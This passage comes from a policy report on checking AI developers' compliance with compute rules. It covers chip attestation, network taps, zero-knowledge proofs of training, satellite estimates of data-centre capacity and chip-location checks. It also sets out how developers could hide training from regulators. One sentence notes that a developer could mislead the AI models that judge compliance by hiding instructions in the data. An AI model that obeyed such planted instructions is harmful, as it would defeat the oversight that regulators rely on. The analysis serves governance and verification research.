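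Readings from individual chips contain more detail. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses data that chips already report about themselves to detect training, and tests this method on 93 training jobs, including 59 disguised as something else. Kimpson and colleagues report 98.2% accuracy, falling to between 43% and 87% for the hardest disguised jobs. The developer controls the software that reports these readings, so they are weak evidence unless the hardware can authenticate them.

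A sensor outside the chip is harder to falsify. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes software that learned the patterns of current a chip draws during declared inference and idle time, then flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short periods in which the chip was training, including training disguised by five different methods. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If that rate held for each chip in a 100,000-chip cluster, the regulator would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

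The method also depends on the reference recording containing only the kind of work the developer says it does. If the developer secretly trains a model while the regulator is recording what is supposed to be inference, the software learns to treat training as normal and later misses it without any sign of a fault. As a safeguard, Scher and Thiergart propose letting inspectors read the code while they make the recording and again whenever the work changes substantially.

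### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

Reinforcement learning would be hard for the regulator to detect even with a perfect classifier, because much of the work is itself inference, as *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out. A developer could have a model generate attempts at a task on one cluster, register the work as customer service, and send the best attempts to a much smaller cluster for training. Limits on the links between the clusters would do little to prevent this, because the attempts are often text, which needs little bandwidth.

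*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. A regulator can still ask what the inference was for. Inference for customers should match their requests, their bills and the network traffic leaving the data centre. Customers also tend to use the same version of a model for some time, while reinforcement learning keeps updating the model that generates the outputs. If a data centre reported reinforcement learning as customer work and inspectors re-ran a sample of it on the released model, many of the outputs would not match.

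Internal use is harder to check because it generates no bills, and its purpose can change later. A developer might use a model to write software in March, then train a new model on the output in June. The March entry in the register was true when the developer wrote it, but the EU's rules may now count those chip-hours towards the new model's training compute. The register therefore has to record where training data came from as well as what the chips were doing, and the developer has to update old entries when it trains on the output of the work they describe.

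## Measurements made and signed by hardware

Compute accounting depends on a register that the developer writes and, often, on readings from the developer's own software. If the chips signed those readings, the developer could not alter them later without invalidating the signature. Chip makers already sell part of this capability as attestation, a statement about a device's state or software, signed with a key held inside the device. Cloud customers use it to check that nobody has tampered with the software handling their data. An AI regulator would need stronger protection against tampering, because the developer has a reason to tamper and may own the chip.

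### How attestation works

NVIDIA builds attestation into its H100 chips, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes. A regulator's check would have five steps:

1. In the factory, the maker fuses a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the secret key can produce one.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that the maker has signed its basic software. It then computes a digest of the software and settings it has loaded.
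3. The regulator sends a challenge, which is a random number that nobody could have predicted.
4. The chip signs a reply containing the digest and the random number.
5. The regulator checks the signature against the maker's certificate, confirms that the number is the one it sent, and compares the digest with that of software it has approved.

The random number prevents the developer from recording a good reply and sending it again after changing the software.

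### What a signed reply proves

A valid reply proves that the sender had the chip's secret key and answered after the regulator sent the challenge. If the key has never left the chip, the regulator can conclude that a genuine chip from that maker had loaded the approved software. Current systems can also show that a chip has loaded the expected model and is running it in an encrypted environment, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers.

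The attestation does not show what a job is for. The same training program, with the same digest, can train a small model or a frontier model. The regulator also learns little from the digest without examining the software it was computed from. Attestation could reveal more if the approved software recorded the data, weights and operations in each job, but someone would have to write that software and developers would have to use it.

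A chip's reply to a challenge shows only what software it is running at that moment. A chip that passes at noon could load different software at one o'clock undetected, unless the regulator repeats the challenge often or the approved software records every restart.

It also covers only the chips the regulator challenges. In the earlier example, the developer could register 9,000 of its 10,000 chips, and all 9,000 could pass. The other 1,000 could still train a model above the EU's threshold over a year. The time a reply takes to arrive can help establish roughly where a chip is, but only if the regulator knows the chip exists.

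Attestation is better suited to showing whether the released model is the one the developer tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proving which version of a model is running is technically tractable and commercially useful, since developers also want to know if an insider has tampered with a model. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that would sign a model's outputs so that others could trace them to a particular set of weights. A regulator could then buy access like any other customer and check that the answers came from the weights named in the test report. The signature would also have to cover filters and other components, because the developer could remove them without changing the weights.

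The size of frontier models makes this difficult. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Just holding the model therefore takes at least 11 chips, and those chips and the links between them would all need protection. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that in May 2026 these security features were still generally unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the largest models.

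### When the developer owns the machines

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated current attestation. A developer that owns its data centre can work on the chips in private for as long as it likes, while one that rents them would normally need the cloud company's help to do the same. If a developer obtained a chip's key, it could sign a statement that the chip was running approved software when it was not, and the statement would pass the regulator's check.

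The regulator can limit the damage by registering a separate key for every chip. A developer would then have to attack each chip it wanted to misrepresent, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers it economically implausible even for a state to do this to thousands of chips. A flaw introduced during design or manufacture would be more serious because it could affect every chip at once. The paper argues that the hardware does not have to be unbreakable, as long as an attack leaves traces that an inspector can find. But the inspector has to be able to visit, and the AI Act gives EU officials no power to enter a developer's data centre.

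Even if the regulator makes no visits, a signed reply from a developer's own machines is stronger evidence than an ordinary declaration. Forging the reply takes deliberate work by skilled people, so a developer could hardly explain a forgery as a clerical error.

The regulator also has to trust the chip's maker, which designs the security features and issues the certificates. Google designs its own AI chips and trains its models on them, so it would be certifying evidence about itself. NVIDIA is independent of most of its customers, but it has invested in OpenAI.

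### The same problem in warhead inspection

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar conflict over who can trust a measuring device. Under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA looked for a way for inspectors to verify plutonium from dismantled weapons. Detailed radiation measurements can reveal secrets of a weapon's design, so the host country feared leaks. The inspectors feared that the instrument would be rigged to approve whatever the host put in front of it.

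Their answer was an information barrier, shielded equipment that would measure the radiation, analyse it internally and show the inspector only whether the object had passed. It would check whether the object contained plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount. Inspectors can test such a device on materials they know should fail, or choose one of several identical copies at random and take it apart. They cannot take a device home after it has measured a secret object, because the host will worry that its memory may still hold secret measurements.

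Russian scientists demonstrated a prototype in 2009, but the parties never put the system into operation. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes two other barriers, CIVET and TRIS, that worked on the same principle. It also notes that after three decades, researchers have not built electronics that both sides trust, beyond extremely simple chips.

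That record is discouraging for AI chips, because an H100 has 80 billion transistors and a regulator's questions about training will change often, unlike the three fixed questions about plutonium. Three newer designs try to avoid the problem. One adds a simpler processor that both sides can inspect, another uses separate machines that check each other, and the third relies mostly on mathematics.

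### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG, which adds a guarantee processor to each AI chip and seals both in a tamper-proof enclosure. All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could record what the chip did and sign a summary. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a separate system would wipe the secret keys and could also disable the chip permanently.

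FlexHEG could provide much stronger evidence than ordinary attestation because the guarantee processor would monitor the work as well as the software. Processors on different chips could combine their records to show that a model took less than a given number of FLOP to train, without revealing the exact figure. They could also show that no model above a compute threshold was ever trained on a particular group of chips. In the example, that would cover the 37 days the developer had not explained, provided all 10,000 chips had the device.

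The regulator and the developer would both have to trust the guarantee processor, the enclosure and the factories that made them. Petrie and colleagues therefore propose publishing the designs, letting all parties monitor production, and taking some finished devices apart to compare them with the designs. Even a perfect device's measurements would not always show what a computation was for. If a model searched a computer system for security flaws, the measurements would not show whether the user planned to fix the flaws or exploit them.

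Nobody had manufactured a FlexHEG device or tested one against physical attack by April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The cost is also unclear, partly because no published work shows how much passing all its data through another processor would slow an AI chip. Petrie and colleagues expect that reaching a high standard of physical security will take several years. As a first step, they suggest combining the security features that chips already have with a custom network card, which would act as the guarantee processor for a whole server or a small group of servers. Locks, seals and cameras would protect the equipment. This arrangement should be easier to build than a tamper-proof enclosure for every chip, but also easier for the owner to defeat.

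### Network taps and re-computation

Cankaya's 2026 draft, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for agreements between rival states, relies on network taps, which are devices that copy the data passing through a cable. The approach does not require a chip that both sides trust. Each tap would continuously compute digests of the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers and send only these to the regulator. The developer would keep the traffic or be able to reproduce it exactly.

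The regulator could later choose some digests at random and require the developer to supply the matching data. If the data was missing or had a different digest, the developer would fail the check. Otherwise, computers in a sealed room at the data centre would repeat the work, check that it produced the recorded output, and then check whether it followed the rules. The room would contain at least three systems, one trusted by the developer, one by the regulator and one by a third party, and they would release a result only if all of them agreed.

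The developer also needs to know that the regulator's tap is not leaking secrets. Each tap would therefore send its output through a fibre splitter, which divides the light between two cables. The developer would receive the same signal as the regulator and could recompute the digests to confirm that the tap had sent nothing else. Both sides would have to trust the splitters, one-way links and enclosures, but these contain no computing logic and are relatively simple to inspect. Each side would also need guards or sensors to make sure nobody rewired them.

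Because the regulator receives the digests in advance, a developer cannot rewrite its records after learning what the regulator wants to check. If taps had been installed in the example, the regulator would have had digests from all 60 days, including the 37 that the developer did not mention. It could ask about those days a year later, using better analysis software than existed at the time.

A dishonest developer would have to get information past the taps, for instance by radio or over the power lines. Cankaya thinks shielding and jamming could reduce these channels to less than a few kilobits per second, which is too slow for most large-scale training. Cankaya also suggests using AI models to judge whether the work complied with the rules, but the developer might try to mislead them, for instance by hiding instructions in the data. A failed match may also come from an honest error, such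 as a faulty chip or a software bug, so Cankaya would have both sides agree in advance on how to investigate one.

The target is for the system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has built the complete system, but some of its parts exist. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* notes that stock exchanges already use taps, and that current taps can process at least 800 gigabits per second. Cankaya has also built software that exactly reproduces the rounding in a small language model's calculations. Without exact reproduction, inspectors would have to tolerate small differences in the results.

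Other parts are less advanced. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is testing whether splitters work at the speeds used inside AI clusters. It has also tried to wipe a rack of servers in a way that proves nothing remains in memory. The first wiping test took about 24 hours, which would seriously disrupt a working data centre.

Inference is easier to monitor, because a tap could enclose a few hundred chips and record mainly text. For training, the tap might have to enclose the entire cluster or handle the far heavier traffic between chips. Cankaya has since called this version of the design outdated. He now thinks that less intrusive ways of capturing the evidence look promising, and that zero-knowledge proofs could replace the sealed room sooner than he had expected.

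### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For example, a developer could keep a set of weights secret and still prove that those weights produced a particular answer. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) proposes a way to produce such proofs for a complete pre-training run.

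Before training, the developer would publish a digest of its dataset, its starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. The regulator would then pick random items from the dataset. The developer would carry out one full training step on them and prove that it had followed the description, which ties the description to work that real chips can perform.

During training, the chips would compute digests of their intermediate results at every step, and network taps would do the same for the data passing between servers. The regulator could choose any step and ask about randomly selected numbers within it. The developer would then repeat the step and prove that those numbers followed from the committed data and procedure. If an error affected 1% of the numbers in a step, a random sample of 4,605 would have about a one in 10^20 chance of missing it.

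The proofs could also include a running total of FLOP. The developer in the example declared 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so it might commit to a maximum of 9 × 10^24. The regulator could then verify that the run stayed below the EU's threshold without seeing the data or the weights, though it could still infer the model's number of layers and approximate size.

The regulator would have to trust the mathematics, the taps, and a public program that checks the proofs. Without taps, a developer could invent a consistent set of digests for a run that never happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that early users could replace the taps with network cards that use attestation, but the regulator would then have to trust a manufacturer again.

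Even a flawless proof would cover only the declared run. It would provide no evidence about the other 37 days in the example unless the taps also recorded traffic that no declared job could explain.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the scheme would add 2–10% to the cost of training, mostly because the chips must produce exactly the same result whenever they repeat a calculation. They measured an overhead of 1.6–8.2% from this requirement in a test on eight H100s with a model of 7 billion parameters. Their estimate is for a model of 405 billion parameters, which Meta trained on about 16,000 chips, so it depends heavily on the small test being representative. Some ways of dividing a model between chips would add more to the cost until engineers write new software for them.

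The full scheme does not exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a usable prototype would take about three years, until mid-2029, and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass for a model with at least a million parameters, which they say nobody has done. (Earlier systems have proved training steps for larger models, but they replaced the chips' actual arithmetic with an approximation.) If proving the backward pass turned out to be impossible, they would have to redesign the scheme. The scheme also has serious omissions for a regulator of current frontier models, because it doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres or models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

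Proofs for inference are closer to practical use. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. That is far too slow to prove every answer, but a regulator needs proofs for only a random sample. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the regulator could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

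### Back doors and privacy

A government that relies on foreign chips may see a built-in monitoring device as a security threat. In July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain back doors, but it is very difficult to prove that a complex chip has no hidden functions. Cankaya cites research on malicious changes to chips that are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

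Supporters of FlexHEG reply that open designs and joint inspection of factories would reduce this risk. Cankaya's reply is stronger because his design lets each country use computers it built itself. But both replies concern chips or devices that don't exist yet. China has good reason to distrust attestation by American chips, much as an American regulator would distrust attestation by Chinese chips.

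Monitoring becomes more threatening when the same device can switch the chip off. In one version of FlexHEG, a chip would stop working unless its owner regularly installed an approved update, for example every three months. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the IAEA cannot disable a nuclear plant in this way, and predicts that many states would reject such control. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several states to approve any rule that the devices enforce, or limiting the devices to verification. A regulator that only wants evidence should choose verification-only devices, because it doesn't need the power to disable chips.

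The privacy objections are strongest for inference, where the traffic contains customers' questions and documents. Cankaya responds that this data would never leave the data centre and that the regulator would see only digests and a verdict. However, the developer would have to store the traffic or be able to recreate it, which may conflict with promises to delete customers' data and would give hackers a valuable target. Deleting the data after a fixed period would reduce the danger, but the regulator could not check anything older. The regulator could avoid much of the problem by starting with training clusters, which handle few live customer requests.

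Developers also worry about exposing their secrets. Even a device that can only approve or reject a job could leak a little information through deliberately timed failures. Cankaya proposes that both sides agree on how many failures to accept before they investigate. Baker and colleagues would limit monitoring to operations with thousands of advanced chips, which would exempt most universities and small companies.

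### What is ready now

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research. The table gives the ratings most relevant to signed measurements, with physical inspection for comparison.

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Available now | Takes many staff and gives no continuous record |
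| Attestation using existing commercial features | Near-term | The owner has physical access |
| Attestation that can resist a state | Needs research and development | Physical attacks and compromised factories |
| FLOP counters that a regulator can trust | Needs research and development | Existing counters are for debugging, and owners can reach them through the chip's basic software |
| FlexHEG | Needs research and development | Nobody has manufactured a device |
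| Cryptographic proof of training | Needs research and development | Current methods are unproven at frontier scale |
| Training that requires several governments' digital signatures | Speculative | No prototype exists |

The paper cites an estimate that mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, the chips would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Network taps could be in place sooner because developers could add them to existing data centres.

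Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations on its own. The three technical layers are security features in chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The three human layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues expect that developers will be able to get around the technical layers until research advances substantially, but that the human layers could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation.

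A regulator can make modest use of the technology in the meantime. It could ask developers to attest which version of a model they are running, starting with models small enough for current security features. It could also require them to submit a daily digest of their training logs, which needs no new hardware. A digest would prevent the developer from rewriting the logs after an incident, though it would not show that they were true when written. For new data centres, the regulator could specify its meters, and the space and cable access for taps, before construction begins.

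## Finding chips and data centres nobody declared

A regulator can install meters and network taps only in data centres it knows about. To find the others, it has to look for things a developer cannot easily hide, such as large buildings, power supplies and purchases of chips. Private researchers already do this with satellite images, permits and court documents. Their results show roughly how large an undeclared project can grow before outsiders notice it.

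### Estimating a data centre's capacity from outside

Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, and a large data centre needs bulky equipment to release that heat outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group's analysts use this equipment to estimate the number of chips inside:

1. They locate a site from company announcements, news or permits. Satellite pictures confirm that it is a data centre if they show cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.
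2. They count the cooling units and measure the fans. Specifications for hundreds of cooling products show how much heat a unit of that size can remove.
3. They divide the total by a "cooling overhead", because the units also remove heat from lighting and power supplies. This gives the power available for computing.
4. They divide that power by the amount each chip needs, including its share of the server and network. If they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

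Suppose a building's cooling units can remove 210 megawatts of heat, and the building uses 1.1 watts in total for every watt of computing. That leaves about 191 megawatts for computing. A chip rated at one kilowatt needs about 1.74 kilowatts including its share of other equipment, so the building could hold roughly 110,000 of them.

Permits can help check estimates of a data centre's capacity. At a Google building in Omaha, the analysts saw seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling-water flow given in a permit converts to almost the same figure. Air-quality permits list backup generators, whose combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand. Generator capacity is becoming a less reliable guide because the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup power than they use.

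Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its cooling model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. The analysts had adjusted the model using the same comparisons, so this range probably overstates its accuracy. They also estimate that 80% of their power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At that level of accuracy, if they estimate 100,000 chips, the true number could be anywhere from about 71,000 to 140,000, even if they have identified the chip correctly.

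Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for the building's size. Amazon's standard data centres can house tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside.

### How much of the world's computing the pictures cover

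Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub began with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By August 2026 it covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia (Epoch AI, *AI Data Centers*). On 3 December 2026 the group estimated its coverage at 46% of world capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The group concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so the remaining capacity is not necessarily hidden.

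Most of the sites are in the United States, and open sources confirm much less about China. Chinese operators often put substations inside buildings, which removes one of the three visual clues. Analysts also depend on permits that local governments publish online, a practice that varies widely between countries.

A regulator cannot find hidden sites by subtracting the chips in known data centres from all the chips ever sold, because the estimates are far too rough. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI chips in late 2025 had the computing capacity of about 15 million H100 chips. A hidden cluster with the capacity of 100,000 H100s would be less than 1% of that total.

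Satellite images are better for checking a known site than for finding an unknown one. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in 2026, examines two sites in detail. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. Images from that month show unfinished foundations, and the steel was still not quite finished in August.

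The other site was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, where aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines in April 2025. According to FAS, 15 were permitted. After public complaints, xAI began removing turbines, and a satellite picture from October shows 12. In both cases, the analysts knew where to look and had a company's statement or permit to compare with the pictures. FAS considers ordinary satellite imagery poorly suited to finding data centres when their location is unknown, because the buildings can look like other industrial sites and smaller ones may occupy existing offices or factories.

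A developer could make the search harder by cooling its chips with river water or spreading them over many ordinary buildings. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that arms-control agreements from SALT I to New START barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring. An AI agreement could likewise ban developers from disguising cooling and power equipment, so that concealment would itself be a violation.

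### Checking where a chip is

A regulator that knows who bought a chip may still not know where it went. This problem has become urgent because American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Most proposals for checking a chip's location rely on how long the chip takes to respond to a message.

A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random challenge, as in attestation, and measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to make the journey twice, so:

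Greatest possible distance in kilometres ≈ 100 × delay in milliseconds

A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore places the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. Shanghai is roughly 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. It could not pass for a chip in neighbouring Malaysia. (Radio signals travel faster than light in fibre, so a cautious regulator would use 150 instead of 100.)

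A slow reply proves much less, because busy networks also cause delays. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 Institute for AI Policy and Strategy paper that developed the proposal, concludes that the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough for enforcing export controls. The most direct way to defeat the method would be to extract the chip's key and leave a device that uses it near the landmark.

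The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Jacob Feldgoise, one of its three authors, explained the findings to Tavenner the following month in an interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* The researchers required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timed replies and physical inspections met all four requirements. GPS, video inspections, inventory software and posting chips back for examination all failed on security, and some also failed on other grounds.

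The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs. Timed replies found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections in every scenario. IAPS had estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET is less optimistic, calling the cost feasible but "non-trivial". It expects the system to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the method's serious shortcomings have received too little attention. Feldgoise said that nobody can know how much smuggling the system would deter.

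A chip can reply only when it is switched on and connected. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timed replies reveal little while chips are in transit or storage, and suggests adding video or on-site inspections. One chip that stops replying may be broken, but a thousand from the same reseller that stop in the same week would justify a visit.

An AI regulator would also get no reply from chips outside the system, including Chinese-made ones. Even a chip that replies from the right building could be training an undeclared model.

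### How many chips have been smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved 660,000 H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing capacity and 3% of the world's. Tavenner cites another estimate of more than 450,000 chips in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's central estimate for those years is similar, at 466,000 physical chips. Its figure in H100-equivalents is higher because newer chips count as more than one H100.

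The researchers estimated the total in two ways. First, they added up the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases raised this to about 530,000. Second, they multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each was likely to sell, which gave about 700,000.

The agreement is encouraging, but both methods depend on guesses about unobserved activity. The researchers assumed for the first method that investigators and journalists detect between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a central estimate of 25%. They based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true rate were half their central estimate, the first method's total would roughly double.

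Third-party records can reveal missing chips, as one of the largest alleged cases shows. According to reporting that Epoch AI cites, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, but NVIDIA counted only about 86,000 at its sites. An investigator would then know which company to ask and that it has to account for about 50,000 chips, though the difference doesn't prove that those chips went to China.

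These estimates leave out the chips that Chinese companies legally rent in foreign data centres. The smuggled chips did not necessarily end up in large clusters. One dealer described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips, which a buyer could install in an ordinary commercial building.

### Location requirements in American law

By 4 December 2026, the United States had not yet required chips to report their location, but Congress was close to deciding whether it should. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make exporters of advanced chips use a "chip security mechanism" to detect diversion. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lets it choose among several mechanisms, including timed replies and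 periodic inspections. Rehman objects that a company could move smuggled chips before an expected inspection, and argues that inspections should therefore be random or at very short notice.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing.

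In November the bill was one of three on chip security that lawmakers were considering adding to the annual defence bill. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, backed a set of chip measures for the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval needed and that the text could appear within days. The same day, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Scott's committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing the company's chips, and that NVIDIA had complied with the export rules (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

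American authorities already track some shipments without such a law. According to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), they have placed hidden location devices in selected shipments they consider likely to be diverted. A device can reveal a smuggling route, but only for the shipment that carries it.

### The smallest project a regulator could find

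The table shows how much power different numbers of H100s would need and how quickly they could reach the EU's threshold, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip and 40% utilisation, as in the earlier examples.

| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Chance of discovery from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 kilowatts | 99 years | Practically none |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 289 days | Low without a tip or a purchase record |
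| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 29 days | Moderate if the site is new, lower inside an existing factory |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 3 days | High, because of its cooling and power equipment |

The last column is a judgement based on the limits of satellite imagery. FAS concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI says it may miss many below 100. A 14-megawatt site is much smaller, yet could pass the EU's threshold in a month. A regulator can therefore be fairly confident of noticing the enormous sites that frontier developers now build, but it may miss smaller sites that can train a model the law covers.

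Research can require far fewer chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, identified 36 improvements in pre-training methods used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett then estimated, from the papers that introduced them, how much computing the researchers had used. About half the improvements would have been possible with no more than eight H100s.

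One of them was the Transformer, the design on which most language models are based. Its inventors used a single machine with eight much older chips, and their published experiments took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, one H100 could repeat them in about 28 hours. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size in the world.

The figures probably understate the computing power that research needs, since papers seldom report failed experiments. Barnett also looked only at pre-training and could not include methods that companies keep secret. Requirements are rising, and if past trends continue, the median improvement in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. But researchers who had to hide would probably learn to manage with less.

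Small experiments also leave a researcher uncertain whether an idea will work in a large model. Scher points out that many promising ideas fail when developers scale them up, so a secret project aiming for the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. But a researcher could instead pass the idea to a developer, which could test it in a declared training run without revealing where it came from.

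A regulator can therefore enforce a rule against very large undeclared training runs partly by watching buildings and chips. If a rule restricts research itself, the regulator will have to rely mainly on people and documents, including tips from insiders. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of people have relevant skills, which is few enough to keep in contact with. Relying on people would work less well as AI systems took over more of the research, because software is much easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists.

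Undetected research also makes later training harder to find, because better algorithms need less computing. If the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year, as in an estimate that Barnett cites, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today will take about 11,000 in two years, and the site's power demand will fall from 140 megawatts to about 16. To keep detecting models of that capability, a regulator would have to find smaller sites every year.

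### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted regular inspections of its declared nuclear material. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a complex that IAEA inspectors visited regularly. Iraq had also enriched uranium partly with giant electromagnets, a method the United States had abandoned after the 1940s, while foreign analysts were looking for more modern equipment. An AI regulator that looks only for giant new data centres could likewise miss a training run spread over many older buildings.

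The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. States that accept the protocol must declare much more, including the manufacture of centrifuge parts and research on nuclear fuel that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and can take samples to look for traces of undeclared work. But the protocol is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

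Two parts of this arrangement would suit AI. Developers could declare large purchases of chips and networking equipment before they build anything, as states do with centrifuge parts. They could also declare sensitive research, even if it needs few chips. A regulator could seldom prove that such a declaration was complete, but it could compare it with hiring, purchases and published papers. The IAEA already analyses scientific literature in this way. Sampling has no obvious equivalent, because training a secret model leaves no telltale particles for inspectors to collect.

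### Inspection rights that nobody uses

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members an even stronger right. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory at short notice, and the accused state may not refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever demanded one, although governments have repeatedly accused one another of breaking the convention.

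A government that suspects an undeclared site has several reasons not to demand an inspection. It may have to reveal how it learned about the site, which could expose an informant or a surveillance method. If inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to be innocent, even if it moved the evidence in time. The accused state may also retaliate by demanding an inspection in return. A quiet request for an explanation carries fewer of these risks.

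A regulator may also be refused access to the sites it suspects, as the IAEA was in North Korea. In 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites after its measurements contradicted the country's plutonium declaration. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The demand had drawn attention to a probable violation, but the agency still could not see the sites.

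The right to demand a challenge inspection can deter violations even if nobody uses it, because it makes them harder to hide. Nobody can tell from the lack of challenge inspections how often this has happened, since a government that decided against cheating would not announce it. The right did not deter Syria, which joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. The organisation that enforces the convention later found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons after that date.

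The threat of inspection also weakens if violators stop expecting anyone to carry it out. Suppose a developer believes there is a 2% chance that a regulator will demand an inspection and a 50% chance that inspectors will then find the evidence. The right to inspect adds only one percentage point to the developer's expected risk of being caught. If the chance of an inspection were 20%, it would add ten points, even if the inspectors were no better at finding evidence.

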